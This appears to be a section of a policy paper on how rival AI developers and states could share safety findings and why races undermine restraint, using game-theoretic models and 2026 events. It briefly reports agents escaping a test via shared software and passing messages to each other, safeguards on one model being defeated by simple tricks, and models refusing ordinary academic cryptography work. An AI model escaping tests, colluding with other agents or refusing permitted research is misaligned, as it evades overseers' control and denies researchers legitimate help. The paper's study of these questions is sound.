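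On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

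Accounts differ on whether the government asked the companies to pause this research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited Reuters as confirming that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, disputes reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

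The companies and the government published the remedy without disclosing the flaw. On 2 December, the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, and any country can follow that advice without knowing how the attacks work. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Other governments, however, have to take the warning on trust, and they can't tell which of their systems to replace first. They also have reason to be suspicious, because one government now knows of weaknesses in systems that its rivals may use, and it has an interest in reading their messages. No public evidence shows that it has exploited the weaknesses, but a rival would be unwise to rule that out.

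The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts the case for careful disclosure and welcomes closer work between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for her work in cryptography, and she has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

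Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser with approval, but they are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. These safeguards could slow the researchers she wants to protect. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) writes that models have begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work, including some that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs fears that such restrictions could strangle independent research in cryptography.

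Goldwasser rightly distinguishes withholding a working attack from stopping the research. Withholding the attack gives defenders time while people replace vulnerable systems, whereas stopping the research gives them time only if nobody else is close to the same discovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they haven't said whether these were the same ones. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed one on general tests, so a third discovery could come soon. Fear of theft is a better reason to protect the findings than to avoid the research.

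### Reports, guardrails and breakthroughs

Under the aggregate model, rivals can pool most of what others need to learn from an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI could have told every developer that its agents had escaped a test through shared software and were passing messages to one another, so that others knew where to look. It could have withheld the exploit code until engineers had repaired the flaw, and kept private any passwords and any transcripts that reveal an unreleased model's abilities. A repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, as the Firefox experiment showed, so those who have to install the repair should get the details first.

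Rivals can also run safety tests on each other's public models without a copy of the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Chinese and American institutes could do the same with released models, though this would miss dangers in the more capable systems that companies use internally.

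Under the weakest-link model, the easiest guardrails to share are shutdown procedures, access controls, emergency plans and standards for protecting model weights. Countries already share standards for cryptographic equipment while keeping their own versions of it secret. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

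Some AI guardrails are harder to share safely. A filter that removes dangerous biology from training data, for example, depends on someone's judgement of which topics are dangerous. A country could share the filter without its list of dangerous topics, but a skilled user might work out some of the list by testing what the filter blocks.

Sharing safety research without sharing capabilities is hardest in the best-shot model, because what makes a breakthrough valuable may also make it hard to give away. Suppose a rival's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the leading state $1,000 billion. The leader has found a method that would cut this chance to 4%, but sharing the full method would also make the rival's systems more capable, which would cost the leader $80 billion. Sharing a limited version would cut the chance to 6% and cost the leader only $10 billion in lost advantage.

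| What the leader releases | Average saving from fewer disasters | Cost of the rival's gain | Net benefit to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The full method | 60 billion | 80 billion | −20 billion |
| The limited version | 40 billion | 10 billion | 30 billion |

A self-interested leader would release the limited version. If the rival gained everything the leader lost in advantage, the two countries together would do better with the full method. The world would therefore still get less safety than it could have. The leader would release the full method only if the disaster would cost it more than 3,500 billion. A government that takes catastrophic risk seriously should therefore be more willing to share, even with a rival it distrusts.

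### Passing a secret through a third party

Blomquist and colleagues suggest two ways to share safety advances without compromising security. A trusted intermediary could receive sensitive material and pass on only what others need. Selective disclosure protocols would specify in advance which details stay secret, as the companies tried to do with cryptography.

A country outside the main rivalry is the natural intermediary. Blomquist and colleagues call such countries potential "safety entrepreneurs", though the states with the most advanced AI are rivals. Singapore already plays a modest part. The international network of AI safety institutes used testing software from Singapore and the UK in a joint trial. Bucknall and colleagues think general testing software like this probably exposes no secrets.

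Technology could reduce the need for trust. A tester could run private questions on a developer's private model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer. The tester would see the score but not the model, and the developer would never see the questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that protected the test data. Both sides would still have to trust the hardware, which is difficult if one side's companies designed it.

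An intermediary can also leak secrets. If five organisations each have a 5% chance of leaking a secret in a year, the chance that at least one does is 23%. Most incident reports don't need an intermediary, and a working attack on the world's encryption probably shouldn't go to five organisations. Intermediaries are most useful for material in between, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, where a leak would be harmful but not disastrous.

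Another weakness of selective disclosure is that the more a country holds back, the less reason its rival has to believe what it shares. A state that receives a safety tool without its source code may reasonably suspect a backdoor. Verification tools should therefore be fully open, even if the systems they inspect are not.

### Tests to run before sharing

A developer can measure entanglement directly by training two copies of a model with the same data and computing power, using the safety method on only one, and comparing their abilities. If the method cut dangerous behaviour by 90% and left scores in mathematics, programming and hacking unchanged, the case for sharing it would be strong. The developer should also let engineers try to turn the method into a performance gain, because a rival would try to do the same.

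A developer could test selective disclosure by giving a team of outsiders only the material it plans to release and asking them to reconstruct what it withheld, using the best AI available. If they succeeded within a week, the omissions would protect very little. The developer would have to repeat the test as models improved.

Governments should also record how long rivals take to make the same discovery independently. If they usually take less than three months, secrecy deprives the world of up to three months of protection and gives the leader only a brief advantage. If they usually take five years, the leader has much more to lose by sharing, and a limited release through an intermediary makes more sense.

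## Do the models hold when developers are racing each other?

The main objection to all three models is that they treat safety effort only as a financial cost, like the price of a dike or a vaccine. In a race, it also weakens a competitor's position. A state that shares a safety method may give up part of its lead, and a developer that slows down to apply one may give up more. If the loss of position matters more than the money, the task is mutual restraint, which Barrett treated separately from the three models.

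### Losing money and losing the lead

In the earlier example of free riding, the country that paid for a testing programme would lose money, but the other countries' gains would do it no further harm. The five countries could solve the problem by splitting the bill.

Suppose instead that the programme delays the country's best AI model by three months, and a rival uses the time to overtake it. The rival's gain now harms the country, and splitting the bill wouldn't help because the country would still be behind. The country would need the rival to wait three months too, and a way to check that the rival was waiting.

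### Two states that can race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. Pausing makes a state's system safe but slows its development. One state eventually wins even if both pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both states.

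A state's average payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

Here s is the chance that the state's own system is safe, and s′ is the chance that its rival's system is safe. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. C is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing).

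The table applies this formula to two equally capable states when the winner takes everything. Under one of the paper's settings, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. The payoffs are multiplied by 100.

| What the two states do | Payoff if a catastrophe costs 100 | If it costs 400 | If it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| This state races, the other pauses | 57 | 20 | −53 |
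| This state pauses, the other races | 6 | −31 | −104 |
| Both race | 28 | −18 | −108 |

When the loss from a catastrophe is 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 28, although both would get 50 if they paused. A promise to pause would not hold without some penalty, because each state would gain by breaking it.

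When a catastrophe means a loss of 400, the two states are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. The students in the weakest-link experiments faced much the same problem. Inspections could be enough to sustain an agreement to pause, because neither state wants to race while the other is pausing.

At 1,000, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races. The gain is small because the rival will probably win anyway, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%.

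With these settings, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and pausing unilaterally becomes worthwhile above about 8.9 times. If the loser kept 30% of the winner's benefits, those thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI would therefore make restraint easier.

Unevenly matched rivals have a different problem. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both sides raced or both paused. When the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times the value of winning, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". More trust wouldn't solve it, since the laggard would race even if it were certain the leader had paused.

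The 15% risk is an assumption, loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, and nobody knows what value governments put on C. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost has risen since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. These show growing concern, but the type of game depends on whether a government thinks a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good or four times worse, and they don't show that. Two of the seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

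### The most reckless developer sets the level

Hirshleifer's weakest-link result was encouraging because nobody could gain by doing less than everyone else. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) keeps the weakest-link rule but adds a prize. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the loosest choice determines the chance of a catastrophe that hits everyone. But looser restrictions also make a developer's technology stronger, and so more likely to win the prize.

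In any pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random, all developers adopt the same level of restriction. A developer stricter than the loosest one would face the same danger as everyone else but have less chance of winning, so it would loosen its restrictions to match. The safest equilibrium depends only on the developer that cares most about winning. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium too.

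Suppose two developers each think a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. If a system that is 10% stronger has odds of about 1.3 to 1 of beating its rival, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium. If the same advantage gives odds of 17 to 1, the chance is 42%. A single developer would take no risk in this example, because it would win anyway. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that developers who fear a catastrophe can still accept a large risk of one when a small advantage is likely to decide who wins.

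Polborn also finds that the risk is usually highest with two rivals. With ten developers, the chances of catastrophe in the example fall to 2.6% and 21%, because a slight advantage is less likely to beat nine opponents than one. This is the opposite of the earlier finding that, under the weakest-link model, a new country can only lower the outcome. Polborn's result holds only if the newcomer is no keener to win than the others.

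### Required safety work and faster racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research to make AI more capable. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that finishes this period sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it has less time to learn how to make its AI safe. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three hoped to gain.

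When the companies race, they spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their combined profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. Capability research would nearly stop, getting only 0.06% of computing power.

Required safety work still helps in this model, but the companies offset part of the benefit. If a regulator made them raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. The companies can respond this strongly partly because the model gives them no income from customers. A real company would have to keep some computing power for paying customers.

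A research breakthrough has a similar effect. If safety research became twice as productive and the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 32%. But safer development makes speed less dangerous, so the companies would race faster, and the chance would fall only to 44%.

If only one of the three companies slows to the cooperative pace, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. Its rivals respond by cutting capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power.

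Gan and Polborn disagree about whether more competitors make a race worse, partly because their models aggregate danger differently. In Polborn's model, a developer that becomes looser than the others creates all of the extra danger. In the main version of Gan's model, the danger is the average of the companies' separate dangers, so each company's own speed has less effect on it as the group grows, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing companies to 75% with three and 81% with four.

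Gan's percentages are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, then calculated how strongly the prize must attract them for them to do so, so the model can't show that the prize drives real companies. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule cuts it to about 4%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no prize is strong enough to make the companies race at the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, although those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

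### When two firms slow down without a government

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic. They study two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. "Pacing" means letting capabilities advance only as fast as safety does.

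Suppose a firm's profits rise by 20% a year when it develops at full speed and fall by 10% when its rival does. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same in every year when capabilities are ahead of safety. The lasting outcomes then depend on that risk and on how fast safety advances.

| Speed of safety progress, compared with full-speed development | Only racing lasts | Racing or pacing can last | Only pacing lasts |
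|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | Risk below 5% a year | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |
| Three quarters as fast | Risk below 2.5% a year | 2.5% to 5% | Above 5% |

In the middle range, the firms are in an assurance game, where each will pace as long as the other does but would race if the other did. Above that range, a firm has reason to slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

Faster safety progress lets firms that pace grow faster, so they gain less by racing. At a risk of 6% a year, pacing can last if safety advances half as fast as full-speed development, and it is the only outcome that lasts if safety advances three quarters as fast. This counts in favour of the best-shot model, because a breakthrough could make restraint easier as well as making each system safer. In Gan's model, companies respond to better safety research by speeding up, but they cannot react to one another's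 progress along the way.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so they might accept a 4% yearly risk of disaster that would appall everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh describe the conditions under which firms would show restraint, but they don't estimate whether real companies meet them. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The percentages in the table are invented.

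### Calls to slow down

The companies' staff and leaders have asked for something like a common rule. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. By mid-September it had 1,386 signatures, according to Fudenberg and Koh. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported him. ABC News noted in the headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

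Rivals' public support for a slowdown is weak evidence that they are in an assurance game, in which each would slow down if the others did. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to agree to slow down, but it would then gain by breaking the agreement.

Critics fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. The worry is reasonable, because a rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leaders in the lead, and the common rule in Gan's model is by definition the one that earns the companies the most in total. But a rule that enriches the leading companies can also prevent a disaster. Governments could reduce this conflict of interest by writing the rule themselves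 and exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

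- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the results and makes sure somebody fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They may eventually want to turn the measures into law, but for now the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves the companies free to decide how much oversight they need. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a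 start". The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta using the same words.

The accord is a weakest-link measure that covers only a few of the relevant developers. It sets a common minimum for most of the leading American developers, but no Chinese company signed it, and neither did Amazon, which makes the open-weight model Ergo.

It also does nothing to limit speed, even though several signatories had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work, within the limits of the 25% example. Gan's model can't show whether the audits will be any good.

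A law requiring the four layers would still let each company choose its own speed. Competition law might also prevent the companies from agreeing on a speed among themselves. Gan notes that even their meetings about standards may raise antitrust concerns. A government could avoid this problem by setting the limit itself, but a limit in one country would leave foreign rivals free to race. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

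### What developers can do while they race

Defenders of the three models can reply that many safety measures do little or nothing to set a developer back in the race. An incident report takes staff time and may be embarrassing, but it doesn't delay the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing fiercely in July 2026 when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own. Security against theft helps a developer keep its lead. Publicly funded researchers can look for a breakthrough without taking part in the race. The objection therefore applies only to the extent that a safety measure slows a developer down or makes its product worse.

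The same work could also make restraint possible later. Rivals can't hold each other to an agreement if they can't tell who is keeping it, and companies often have stronger models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can hide their progress for a fixed time. In the example where safety advances half as fast as full-speed development, suppose the firms discount future profits by 15% a year. With a 5.5% yearly risk of disaster, pacing can last only if firms can't hide a breakaway for more than about a year. With a 7% risk, it can last even if they can hide one for more than four years. Below 5%, pacing can't last even if firms can't hide anything.

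Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by working inside the companies. The accord's auditors could do the same if rivals learned of their findings. But according to Gan, the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a company could pass every audit without its rivals knowing whether it had sped up.

A limit on capability research would be harder to check than a limit on the size of a data centre. The same chips can serve customers, test safety or train a stronger model, so an inspector would need to know what the chips were being used for. Developing that kind of inspection takes research, and rivals can share the results with relatively little danger. It makes sense to start this research before there is an agreement to verify, because negotiators are unlikely to accept a limit that nobody can check.

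### Where a race does the most damage

A race probably undermines the weakest-link model the most. A developer can now benefit from doing less than the others, since looser guardrails may put it ahead while everyone shares the danger. Paying the laggard to adopt safeguards also becomes more expensive, because the payment has to make up for a lost chance of winning as well as the cost of the safeguards.

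Racing affects the best-shot model less, because it makes developers slower to adopt an expensive method but doesn't stop somebody else from discovering one. The aggregate model is probably affected least, as long as rivals can't learn from the reports how to catch up. Even so, a company about to be overtaken has more reason to keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

The best evidence would come from watching how careful developers respond to careless ones. If Polborn's model is right, guardrails should converge on the loosest level among serious competitors. They hadn't done so by late 2026, when simple tricks that defeated the safeguards of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 failed against protected Claude models. If such differences last while the two sides compete for the same customers, stronger guardrails probably do little harm to a developer's competitive position, and racing undermines the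 weakest-link model less. If careful companies drop their safeguards soon after a less careful rival catches up, the objection is correct.

Regulators could test Gan's prediction more directly by requiring each frontier developer to report confidentially how it divides its computing power. They could then see whether capability research speeds up after a new safety requirement takes effect. Since AI companies are expanding quickly anyway, regulators would learn more by comparing the developers covered by the requirement with those that aren't.
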